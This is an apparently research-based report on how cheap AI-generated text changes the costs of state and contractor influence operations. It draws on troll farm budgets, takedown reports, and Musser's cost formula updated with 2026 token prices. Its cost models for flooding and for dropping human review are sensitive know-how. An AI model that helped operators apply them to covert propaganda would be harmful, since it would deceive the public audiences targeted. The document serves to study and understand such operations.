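# How Cheap AI-Generated Text Changes the Economics of Influence Operations

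## Influence operations and the two ways they spend money

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change what an audience believes, discusses or does. Governments, political parties and marketing firms working for hire all run them. The deception usually concerns who is speaking. For example, a paid employee in one country posts as a student or a mother in another, or a website with no real newsroom presents itself as a local paper. The message may be true, and *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines the term without regard to the message's truth or the sender's identity. The paper counts well over a hundred such operations, from dozens of countries, that Meta and Twitter had removed since 2016. Some targeted foreigners and others targeted the operators' own compatriots. In 2020, for example, Facebook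 suspended fake personas with links to Brazilian lawmakers that posted about Brazilian politics.

Influence operations need a steady supply of text, and for years they paid people to write it. A troll farm is an organisation that pays staff to post under false identities; the best-known one worked from St Petersburg. Language models, AI systems that produce text on request, can now write a competent post for a fraction of a cent. This removes most of the cost of writing but leaves an operator's other costs unchanged.

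### From a draft to an effect

Before a post can change what anyone thinks or does, somebody has to write and check it, an account has to publish it, and an audience has to see it.

One batch of posts illustrates these stages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a takedown report (a company's public account of an operation it has removed), describes a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian-origin network on Telegram and X. The user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI's investigators found six of them on X, each on a different account. X recorded more than 150,000 views for the most-viewed tweet, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, and 57 for the least-viewed, posted by an account with 827. The first tweet got more than 2,600 times as many views as the second, though all the tweets cost the same to write. Six tweets are a small sample,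 but differences in writing quality are unlikely to explain the gap because the tweets came from the same prompt. OpenAI concluded that the gap was probably due to follower counts.

Much of the work in an influence operation comes before the writing. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides an online operation into ten phases, the first of which is acquiring assets. An operator needs an internet address and accounts, and usually an email address or phone number for verification. It must also disguise the accounts with stolen or generated profile pictures. Some operators appear to buy their assets second-hand. For example, OpenAI found a Facebook page called "Kenya Watchtower" that was originally named "Farmtown5".

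Nimmo and Hutchins use "engagement" for any attempt to interact with people outside the operation, whether or not it succeeds. Their example is Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network whose posts typically drew responses only from its own accounts. Even real responses are weak evidence of influence. Goldstein and colleagues call clicks and shares inadequate proxies for it, and add that intelligence agencies have a history of inflating the impact of their own operations for bureaucratic gain.

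### Flooding and targeted persuasion

Operators spend their money in two broad ways, which differ in what they are trying to achieve.

Flooding means posting so much material that other speech becomes hard to find, hear or process. The operator wants to bury a story or derail a discussion, so no single post has to convince anybody. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. They found that these posts avoid arguing with critics and mostly cheer for the country and the Party, and inferred that the purpose is to change the subject. Goldstein and colleagues explain the strategy by noting that readers' attention is already scarce. A distraction operation succeeds if readers never consider the unwelcome information, whatever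 they think of the posts that displaced it.

Targeted persuasion uses messages or conversations to change the views of chosen people or groups. It has to get their attention and remain credible when they look closely. Poor arguments, or a persona who gets the local slang wrong, can ruin the attempt. Operators therefore spend heavily on things other than the message. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation that built a fake research body, the International Burke Institute, with a list of eminent experts and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. Investigators sampled 36 articles from its website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operation used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, and those posts typically drew few views.

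Flooding and persuasion can look alike from outside, because persuasion can also use volume. In astroturfing, many accounts voice the same opinion to convince readers that it is common. One network in OpenAI's February 2026 report published articles defending an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina, then posted comments beneath them from a range of accounts. Astroturfing still counts as persuasion, because it works only if readers believe it, while a flood can bury other speech even if nobody believes it.

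The method of delivery is a poorer guide to an operator's purpose. Nimmo and Hutchins separate "indiscriminate" from "targeted" engagement, and they count posting under a hashtag as targeted because it aims at a specific audience. But an operator might post there to win over the people who follow the hashtag or to make it useless to them.

### Measuring how far an operation spreads

Because effects on belief are so hard to observe, analysts often measure spread instead. Their usual instrument is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020 in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. It sorts operations into six categories by observable evidence, so that researchers can compare them while they are still running:

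1. The material stays within one community on one platform. OpenAI gave this rating in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) to a likely Chinese network that criticised American tariffs and technology policy on X.
2. The material reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms. OpenAI placed the Rybar activity at the top of this category and the Burke Institute at the lower end.
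4. It leaves social media and mainstream media amplify it. Two operations in OpenAI's February 2026 report scored a low Four because they had placed articles on Argentine and African news sites, although both had little impact on social media.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

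OpenAI's ratings can change with the evidence. In 2024 it put a Russian operation called "Stop News" in Category Three, largely because British websites appeared to have partnered with the operation. Researchers, including the French agency VIGINUM, later showed that the partnerships were probably fictitious and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to insert their content. In *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two.

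*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek virality but fits poorly where wide exposure is unnecessary, as in one-to-one conversations or the slow cultivation of a community. The AI company Anthropic made the same point in April 2025, after it found a firm running fake political personas for clients. Flooding is similarly hard to rate, because a flood that drives people away from a single hashtag has worked even if it never leaves Category One. An analyst who reads a low rating as proof of failure will misjudge some operations of both kinds.

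### What the money buys

An operation's fixed costs stay the same however many posts it publishes, while its marginal cost is the cost of one more post. Generation cost is the cost of producing one usable item, including model use and human review, and distribution cost is the cost of getting that item in front of people.

| | Generation | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Setting up or adapting a model; training staff to use it | Building websites and personas; gathering followers |
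| Marginal | Writing or model charges; reviewing drafts, including those thrown away | Advertising; payments to intermediaries; replacing banned accounts |

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, assumed that a typical social media post takes 40 tokens. At the time, OpenAI's largest model cost $0.00006 a token and a competing model from Cohere cost $0.000015, or 0.24 and 0.06 cents a post. For an operator running a model on its own machines, Musser allowed up to ten times the higher figure. Even at those now outdated prices, generating a post cost very little compared with the wages of the person checking it.

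How much checking an operation needs depends on its aim. Musser expected most operators to have a person approve each draft, so the cost depends on the usable rate, the share of outputs that the operator would actually post. He made an exception for operations meant to distract, where the quality of individual posts does not matter and the operator can automate the whole process. He also stressed that his model covers only writing, which for some operations may cost less than maintaining false accounts or finding the right channels. The Chinese operator in OpenAI's February 2026 report, for instance, recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of one campaign's accounts within days.

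Operators also choose between monitored and open-weight models. With a monitored model, users send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can inspect or refuse the requests and ban accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer seeing how they use it, but this takes hardware and some skill, so more of the cost is fixed.

The same Chinese operator shows how this choice weakens enforcement. In October 2025 the user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. About two weeks later the user returned for help polishing a status report on what was plainly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. The public record is also incomplete,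 because AI companies can describe only the operators who use their services. This one came to light because it used ChatGPT to edit its reports.

### The old tradeoff

When people did all the writing, influence operations had to divide their writers' hours between flooding and persuasion. A hypothetical troll farm with ten employees working eight hours each has 80 hours of labor a day. If a generic comment takes three minutes and a reply tailored to one reader's history and concerns takes thirty, the farm can produce 1,600 comments, 160 replies, or a mix of the two each day. In general, if a tailored message takes *t* minutes and a generic one takes *g* minutes, the operator gives up *t/g* generic messages for each tailored one, which is ten in this example. Tailoring is worthwhile only if one tailored message does more for the operator's purpose than ten generic ones.

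Operators who wanted volume could use copypasta, the same text posted many times from different accounts, which spreads the cost of one piece of writing over hundreds of posts. It also makes the operation easier to detect, since identical wording is easy to search for. Twitter changed how it calculated trending topics to reduce the influence of automated accounts, and Goldstein and colleagues report that some well-funded state operators then moved towards more developed personas run by people. Enforcement can also discourage operators from building personas. A convincing persona takes months to build, and an operator who expects to lose it may decide it is not worth the investment and settle for distraction.

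A model that writes either kind of message in seconds brings *t* and *g* close together, at least for drafting. Reviewing still takes time, and so does learning enough about a reader to tailor a message. A later section gives the formal comparison.

### The 2023 forecast

In January 2023, Josh Goldstein, Girish Sastry, Micah Musser, Renée DiResta, Matthew Gentzel and Katerina Sedova published the best-known prediction of what would follow. Their report came from a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and drew on a workshop of 30 specialists in October 2021. Models of that period became incoherent over long passages and invented facts, and the most capable ones were private or available only through monitored services.

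The report's forecast covers actors, behaviour and content, a scheme taken from the disinformation researcher Camille François. Cheaper writing would attract more, and more varied, propagandists, and firms that sold propaganda for hire would gain an advantage by automating. Campaigns would grow, and expensive tactics, such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it to others, would become cheaper. Chatbots might argue with targets one at a time. The writing would also improve, most of all for operators who did not know their audience's language or culture, and operations would be harder to find once they stopped copying and pasting the same text. *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, a summary of the report, adds that propagandists would probably turn to open-source models if developers restricted the best ones.

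They had high confidence that language models would be useful to propagandists, but much less confidence about how. They called the exercise inherently speculative and described its scenarios as possibilities, not inevitabilities. In their account, a model must exist, the operator must have access to it and distribute its text, and the text must change what somebody believes. Cheaper text directly affects only part of this process. A forecast of lower costs and more entrants could prove right even if operations achieved no more than before.

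The report also did not say which strategy would gain more. It predicted both automated volume, which favours flooding, and personalised articles and chatbots, which favour persuasion. It described the return on personalisation as uncertain, because that would depend on how persuasive machine-written text is and how much more a closely tailored version achieves than one or a few articles written by a person for everybody.

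## What a human troll farm costs

Cheaper writing can save an operator at most what it used to spend on writers. The fullest public accounts of a troll farm come from Project Lakhta, the parent of the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company whose staff posed as Americans online before the 2016 presidential election. They include the project's total spending and the price of some of its advertising, but not what it paid its writers. Estimates of the cost per post are therefore based on job advertisements and press reports.

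### Project Lakhta's accounts

The project's finances became public in 2018, when American prosecutors charged its chief accountant, Elena Khusyaynova, with conspiracy. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent David Holt (2018) described the financial documents she kept. About once a month she sent an itemised budget to Concord, a pair of companies that the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin controlled, and asked for the money. Concord paid through about fourteen bank accounts and labelled the payments as software support.

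| Period | Roubles | Dollars | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 720 million | $12 million | Actual spending |
| 2017 | 733 million | $12.2 million | Actual spending |
| January to June 2018 | Over 650 million | Over $10 million | Proposed budget |
| January 2016 to June 2018 | Over 2 billion | Over $35 million | Proposed budget |

Holt converted at 60 roubles to the dollar. The figures for 2016 and 2017 are the most reliable, because Khusyaynova compiled them after the project had spent the money. The project may have spent less in 2018 than she proposed. For example, she budgeted more than 107 million roubles for April 2018, but Holt lists requests to Concord totalling 53 million for that month. His list may be incomplete. Either way, the project's monthly budget grew from about 60 million roubles in February 2017 to over 114 million in June 2018.

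Much of this money paid for work unrelated to the United States. The project also targeted audiences in Russia, Ukraine and the European Union, and its dozen companies included news outlets such as the Federal News Agency. As the US Department of Justice noted in *Russian National Charged with Interfering in U.S. Political System*, only a portion of the $35 million was spent on American targets, and the charges remain allegations. The figure of $12 million a year is therefore an upper limit on the price of interfering in an American election.

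The budgets had these lines:

- **Administration:** office rent, utilities and rubbish collection. Khusyaynova also handled salaries, travel and furniture.
- **Information technology:** domain names, and proxy servers, which hide where a user is connecting from.
- **Social media marketing:** purchased posts, promotion of news items, account-management software, and advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and the Russian network VKontakte.
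- **"USA, EU":** Instagram, Facebook advertising and "activists".
- **Other items:** "bloggers", "developing accounts" on Twitter, online videos, and rented software that managed tweets and generated followers.

Holt gives amounts for only a few of these expenses. In the first half of 2018, Khusyaynova submitted expenses of 3.7 million roubles for Facebook advertisements, 385,000 for Instagram, and 1.1 million for "bloggers" and Twitter accounts. The total is about 5.2 million roubles ($86,000), or 0.8% of a budget of more than 650 million roubles.

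The ratio understates what the project spent on reaching an audience. It leaves out VKontakte advertising, purchased posts, activists, the follower software and the wages of staff who spent years building up pages and accounts. The budget in the denominator also covers work in several countries. If American operations received a tenth of that budget and accounted for all of the 5.2 million roubles, the share would be 8%.

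### Staff and payroll

According to the US Department of Justice's February 2018 *Indictment* of the Internet Research Agency, the company employed hundreds of people and had departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, information technology and finance. By July 2016, more than eighty employees worked on the "translator project", which focused on the United States.

The writers, whom the company called specialists, worked day and night shifts to match American time zones, and managers gave them lists of American holidays. Other staff checked that the posts sounded American. They also advised on the mix of text, graphics and video, how many accounts to run, and which accounts should publish and which should promote. Analysts tracked likes, comments, reposts and audience growth.

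A machine that writes posts would have replaced only some of the troll farm's labour. Two employees spent about three weeks travelling around the United States in June 2014 to gather intelligence. Others persuaded real Americans to help with rallies, and paid one to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform.

Neither court filing reveals how much of the budget went on pay, which is the figure that matters most here. Two rough calculations are possible:

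- Musser cites a 2014 *BuzzFeed* article that put the Internet Research Agency's budget for that year at $10 million and its staff at 600. The company had set aside half the money to pay out in cash, probably as wages.
- He also cites job advertisements from 2014 and 2015 that offered 40,000 roubles a month. At that wage, 600 people would cost 24 million roubles a month, about a third of the 73 million that the company requested for September 2016.

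Together they suggest that pay took between a third and a half of the budget, although the headcount, wage and budget come from different years. Writers' pay would be a smaller share, since many employees did other jobs. At the same wage, eighty people on the American project would cost 3.2 million roubles a month. That is 4% of the September 2016 budget but nearly four times the monthly average of the advertising, blogger and Twitter items in the 2018 accounts, which suggests that the American operation spent far more on people than on advertisements.

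### The cost of one post

Musser starts his estimate by dividing a writer's hourly wage, *w*, by the number of posts the writer produces in an hour, *L*, so each post costs *w/L* in wages. He found three sources for wages and two for output, all about Russian operations. Wages are in 2022 dollars.

| Employer and origin of the figures | Hourly wage | Posts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, job advertisements, 2014 and 2015 | $2.86 to $9.53 | Not given |
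| Internet Research Agency, *BuzzFeed* article, 2014 | $3.62 to $5.44 | 5 to 6.25 tweets |
| Cyber Front Z, *Fontanka* report, 2022 | $1.41 to $2.78 | 20 to 25 comments |

Cyber Front Z is a later operation that appears to have some link to the Internet Research Agency. A reporter from *Fontanka*, an independent St Petersburg publication, interviewed for a job there and received an offer to write 200 comments a shift.

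At the lowest wage, $1.41 an hour, and the highest output, 25 posts an hour, a post costs about $0.06. At the highest wage, $9.53, and the lowest output, 5 posts, it costs $1.91. To estimate the average, Musser drew wages and outputs at random many times, assuming that every value in each range was equally likely and that the two were independent. A short calculation gives the same average. The average wage is $5.47 an hour, and the average time per post is ln(25/5)/(25 − 5), or 0.0805 hours, a little under five minutes. Multiplying the two gives $0.44.

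The $0.44 figure is less reliable than it looks because it averages cheap comments with much more expensive tweets from persona accounts. Matching each employer's wages to its own output gives a cost of $0.06 to $0.14 per comment at Cyber Front Z and $0.46 to $1.91 per tweet at the Internet Research Agency. The average falls outside both ranges, and no known employer paid it. For a flood of comments, a better starting estimate is about $0.10 each, and for posts from accounts that have to maintain a persona, it is closer to $1.

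The inputs have other faults. The wages come from advertisements, one job offer and one press estimate, and Musser had to guess that employees worked between 160 and 240 hours a month. The rouble collapsed in late 2014, which accounts for much of the spread in the advertised wages. The output figures are what employers demanded, and staff may have produced less. Musser notes that his average is close to the 50 cents a post in the popular story about China's paid commentators, but this adds little support for his estimate because King and colleagues dispute that story.

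His figure also covers only the writer's wage. If pay made up half of Project Lakhta's budget or less, with the rest going to expenses such as rent, equipment and advertising, the full cost of a post was at least twice his figure.

### Prices and output at two contractors

The Internet Research Agency belonged to its funder, but other operators work for clients. The best documented of these is the Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations firm directed by Russia's Presidential Administration. Since 2022 it has helped run Doppelganger, a campaign that publishes pro-Russian articles on copies of well-known news sites. The firm's files have leaked more than once, and the FBI has described other files in court.

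The copies cost very little. In the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent traced payments for a related set of invented news brands, such as Holyland Herald and Warfare Insider. Nine of these sites cost $250.76 to set up, or about $28 each, including a first subscription to website software.

Getting readers to the articles was harder. Search engines generally did not list the cloned sites, and anyone who typed in the bare address found a blank or error page, so the operators spread links through fake profiles and paid advertisements. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) estimates spending on the advertisements from 480 leaked screenshots of the firm's Facebook advertising accounts and more than 8,000 advertisements that researchers had already detected. After the European Union sanctioned the Social Design Agency in July 2023, its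 advertisements still drew over 123,000 clicks in the EU, though a click shows only that somebody opened the page. Meta earned at least $338,000 from these advertisements, or about $2.75 a click, which is six times Musser's average for writing a post.

The investigative outlet VSquare reported in 2024 that the firm claimed, in a leaked document, that its "Russian Digital Army" had produced 33.9 million comments in the first four months of that year. The firm also counted 39,899 "content units". Most of these were 31,059 posts, 4,641 videos, 2,516 memes and 1,455 articles, according to the Ukrainian news site Euromaidan Press.

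The firm's staff could not have written that many comments. The total averages 280,000 a day, and the files list eight "commentators" and one "bot farm operator". At Cyber Front Z's rate of 200 comments a shift, the firm would have needed 1,400 people working every day. At $0.44 each, the comments would have cost almost $15 million, more than Project Lakhta spent in all of 2017. Either software posted nearly all of them, presumably with a lot of repetition, or somebody inflated the count. The 1,455 articles, about twelve a day, are a far more plausible workload for a staff of writers.

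The Social Design Agency also appears to buy services from others. According to JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia's hybrid attacks against Armenia*, files from a later leak include price lists for so-called research centres in Israel and Egypt.

Rybar, the Russian-origin network whose seven tweets appeared in the previous section, is one such contractor. One of its users asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed clients. The services included running X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual "investigative journalism" site about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. The same user edited plans for interference in several African countries, some of which included recruiting local agents and organising large events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, about what Project Lakhta spent every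 eighteen days in 2016. This was a proposal, so the figure shows only what Rybar thought a client might pay, and OpenAI could not find any activity on the ground that matched it. Much of the money would have gone on things other than text.

### What quotas reward

A client who pays for influence wants to distract or persuade people, but can't easily tell whether that has happened and can easily count comments. At Cyber Front Z, a target of 200 comments per eight-hour shift left a writer 2.4 minutes for each one. A writer could meet that target with comments nobody read, but would fall behind after spending half an hour on a reply that changed a reader's mind. A firm that reports its output to a client has the same incentive. If this argument is right, troll farms and contractors will post large numbers of comments even where they reach nobody.

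The records contain clearer evidence of quotas than of payment per item. Cyber Front Z appears to have offered a regular wage. The Internet Research Agency paid bonuses, but they made up about one million of the 73 million roubles it requested for September 2016, and the US Department of Justice did not explain what staff had to do to earn them. Writers probably felt more pressure from the risk of missing a target than from the chance of extra pay.

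The strongest support for the argument is a leaked planning file from the Social Design Agency, available in English as the Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026*. It sets monthly targets for eight projects, among them:

- **A fake think tank:** 230 texts, 500 images and 300 social media posts.
- **"Opinion-Leader Circles":** 2,000 messages placed on social media.
- **"AI News", for France:** 90 video clips in six formats each, counted as 540 videos.
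- **"Russian Wave":** 200 long articles and 200 news items, plus 400 of each in translation.
- **An imitation of Wikipedia for Germany:** 100 edited articles, and 500 rounds of "training" AI platforms on them.

None of the eight has a target for readers or changed opinions. The closest is a monthly analysis of how the firm's narratives spread among opinion leaders. Court exhibits from 2024 show that the firm also set output targets for individual staff. It expected some employees to produce three or four pictures, videos and memes a day, according to The Record's *DOJ seizes dozens of domains used in Russian influence campaigns*.

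Other files, by contrast, focus on how much attention the operations received. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes reports and chats that reached officials in the Presidential Administration. One claims ten million views for a false story that Armenia's prime minister had bought a villa in Marseille. Another claims 86 million for a false story about a Dubai apartment for the Ukrainian president's mother. A report on an operation that left pigs' heads outside mosques around Paris ends with a long list of press coverage. After a vandalism campaign in Germany, one participant told an official, "Deutsche Welle is writing about us." The broadcaster RFE/RL found that the firm took credit for a meme about President Zelensky that Elon Musk shared on X and that was reshared 86,000 times. If that claim is true, at least one of the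 firm's products reached a very large audience.

The Internet Research Agency's managers measured engagement and corrected posts that did not sound American, but they also cared about volume. When they reviewed a Facebook group called "Secured Borders" in September 2016, they criticised its specialist for a "low number of posts dedicated to criticizing Hillary Clinton".

Contractors supply whatever their client counts, and the Social Design Agency's clients hear about views and headlines as well as items. All three are poor measures of influence. Headlines can be misleading because an exposé can help a contractor even when its work has persuaded nobody. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, studied more than 3,000 leaked documents and concluded that outsiders had overestimated Doppelganger's impact. They also found that the Social Design Agency had used countermeasures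 against it to strengthen its own position.

The client may also want activity for its own sake. Laine and colleagues quote a message whose writer argues that taking part in more influence campaigns strengthens Russia's image as a global power. An official who believes this gets what they want from a contractor who delivers volume. A firm with targets like those in the 2026 plan gains from cheap text as soon as it can meet them with fewer staff, whether or not its audience grows.

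### The effect on voters in 2016

The Internet Research Agency's American campaign is a rare case where researchers could compare a troll farm's output with what happened to its audience. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards whether and how they had voted. The researchers also collected eight months of posts from every account these people followed, 1.2 billion in all, and picked out those from accounts Twitter had identified as foreign operations.

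Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one of the campaign's posts in their Twitter timelines, but 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, respondents had an average of four Russian posts a day in their timelines (the median was zero), compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly went to people who already favoured Donald Trump.

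Exposure was also concentrated among a few accounts, with 1% of the Russian accounts producing 89% of the exposures, mostly because ordinary users retweeted their posts. The other 99% added little to what these respondents could have seen, but someone still had to create and run them.

The researchers tested whether people with more exposure changed their views more between the first and last surveys. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight policy issues, their ideology or how far apart they thought the two candidates were. For 17 of 18 such measures, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually regarded as a small effect. Their central estimate for votes was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour.

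The top of that interval is almost exactly Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, the narrowest that Eady and colleagues considered. The study alone therefore cannot rule out a shift large enough to matter in one very close state. Such a shift would be at the edge of what the data allow, and Hillary Clinton would also have needed to win other states that Trump won by larger margins. The concentration of posts among committed Republicans makes such a shift even less likely.

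The study is limited as evidence about the whole operation because it covers only Twitter, and the Internet Research Agency also had groups with hundreds of thousands of followers on Facebook and Instagram. It records which posts could have appeared in a timeline, not which ones people read. Exposure was not random, so the results are correlations. Most of the exposure also fell on a few strong Republicans, so the results are little evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters.

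Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, which gave them a reason to distrust the election result. They did not test this in their survey. If they are right, Russia benefited largely from the publicity that followed, and the number of posts the specialists wrote each shift mattered little.

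## How much a language model saves on writing

Musser (2023) estimates that a post written by a person costs about $0.44 on average across the range of wages and outputs he assumed. He then calculates the cost when a language model drafts the post and a person decides whether to use it. His prices and models are out of date, but the formula still works with newer numbers.

### The cost of a reviewed post

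Writing a post by hand costs *w/L*, the writer's hourly wage divided by the number of posts written in an hour. With a model, the same employee writes prompts and reads drafts, and gets through them α times as fast as writing from scratch. Each draft then costs *w/(αL)* in wages, plus *IC*, the model's charge for producing it. Some drafts are no good. At a usable rate of *p*, the operator needs 1/*p* drafts on average for each post, so a post costs:

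(*w/(αL)* + *IC*) / *p*

Suppose reviewing is five times as fast as writing, the model costs one cent a draft, and three drafts in four are usable. Reviewing a draft then costs a fifth of the $0.44 in wages for writing a post, or 8.8 cents, and the model brings the total to 9.8 cents. Because only three-quarters of drafts are usable, each usable post costs 9.8/0.75, or about 13 cents, a saving of 70%. A post that took a little under five minutes to write now takes about 77 seconds of prompting and reading, including the time lost on rejected drafts.

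Wages make up 90% of the cost of each draft in this example. If the charge for using the model is negligible, a reviewed post is cheaper than a handwritten one whenever α is greater than 1/*p*. An operator who has to read four drafts to find a good one saves money only if reading them takes less time than writing one post.

The formula also implies an upper limit on the saving. Even if the model were free and every draft usable, somebody would still have to read each one, at a cost of *w/(αL)*. If reviewing is five times as fast as writing, the saving cannot exceed 80%.

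If the operator posts every draft unread, the only remaining cost is the model's one cent per post, 98% less than with human writers. Switching from human writers to reviewed drafts saves 31 cents a post, and dropping the review saves another 12. The second saving is smaller, but it cuts the remaining cost from 13 cents to one and removes the limit that staff hours place on volume.

### Musser's results

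Because the inputs were uncertain, Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range. On average, the model broke even with human writers when 25% of its outputs were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%.

Most of that result comes from α. Setting the two costs equal gives a break-even rate of 1/α + *IC* × *L/w*. Over Musser's ranges, the first term averages 0.20 and the second about 0.04. He based his range for α (2 to 10) on studies of programmers using code-suggestion tools, and he had no comparable figures for propagandists. Any doubt that checking a tweet is like checking a line of code therefore applies equally to the 0.25.

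Models of the time probably passed this threshold anyway. Musser cites an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-3, a 2020 model, for 18 propaganda articles, and only two were off topic. Counting the other 16 as usable gives a rate of 89%, though staying on topic is a low standard.

Musser's best-known estimate is that an operator producing ten million posts would save a little over $3 million if three-quarters of the model's outputs were usable. The interval runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Ten million posts is a realistic number for a few governments. Musser estimated from Twitter's public data that Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey were each linked to accounts that had posted more than that in total before December 2021.

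Actual savings would often be smaller. Many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts were automated quotations from the Quran, so there were no writers to replace. The total also uses the average cost of 44 cents, which is too high for simple comments. If a comment costs ten cents to write by hand, a language model would cut that to four cents under the same assumptions, saving $600,000 on ten million comments. The cost of a persona's post would fall from a dollar to 28 cents, saving $7.2 million on ten million posts. Language models therefore save the most on writing that was already expensive, as long as a person still reviews every draft.

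### Token prices in 2026

Musser's estimate of one cent for *IC* was roughly the middle of a range that included estimates for operators running models on their own machines. For commercial services, he counted the 40 tokens of the finished post but not the prompt, which companies also charge for. The table below assumes a 500-token prompt for each post. The 2026 prices come from OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, Google's price list and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The 2023 input price comes from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of token prices.

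| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $30 | $60 | $17.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, off-peak | $0.22 | $0.66 | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, peak hours | $0.44 | $1.32 | $0.27 |

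A post written with Luna costs less than a hundredth of what the same post cost with GPT-4. Some models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers bill for it as output. A thousand tokens of reasoning per post would add $1.20 to Luna's cost for 1,000 posts, so each post would still cost less than a seventh of a cent.

These are the cheap models in each company's range, but they are much better than anything Musser considered. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* reports OpenAI's claim that Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier, and that a task that cost a dollar with those models costs about six cents with Luna. Competition explains part of the fall in price. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices.

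Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely, largely because they measure different things:

- Du compared list prices and found a 600-fold drop between GPT-3 in June 2020 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Among the cheapest models, prices halved about every 1.1 years, while the most expensive showed no steady decline. Du sorted models into tiers by price, so a model that became cheap enough changed tier, which makes the rate within each tier hard to interpret.
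- Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of reaching a given score on standard tests. Between April 2024 and November 2025 it fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier put the rate at anywhere from 9 to 900 times a year.
- Data from the payments company Ramp show what American businesses actually pay. Their average price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. Some of that fall came from customers switching to simpler models.

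The price of generating short political comments is probably falling at one of the slower rates. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Writing a plausible tweet is closer in difficulty to achieving the lowest scores, and models that could do it were already cheap in 2024.

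Prices can also rise. When DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April 2026, it charged $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. Its output price has since more than doubled, even off-peak. The increase hardly matters to an influence operation, because a thousand posts at DeepSeek's peak rate still cost less than one post by a human writer.

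With Luna's price in Musser's formula and everything else unchanged, the cost of a reviewed post falls from 13.1 cents to 11.8, and the average break-even rate falls from about 0.25 to 0.20. More than three years of steeply falling prices have therefore made a reviewed post only about 10% cheaper. The cost of an unreviewed post has fallen from one cent to 0.015 cents, so a reviewed post now costs about 800 times as much as an unreviewed one, up from 13 times.

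Operators who review drafts may have gained more from better models than from cheaper ones, because better drafts need less attention. If the usable rate rose from 0.75 to 0.95 and reviewing went from five to ten times as fast as writing, a reviewed post would cost 4.6 cents, though both improvements are guesses.

### When an operator can drop the review

Whether to drop the review depends on how much harm a bad post does. Suppose that each bad post that gets through costs the operator *h* dollars, for example because it exposes an account or makes a persona look ridiculous. Reading a draft costs *w/(αL)*, and a fraction 1 − *p* of drafts are bad. If the reviewer catches all of them, the review is worth paying for when:

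*h* × (1 − *p*) > *w/(αL)*

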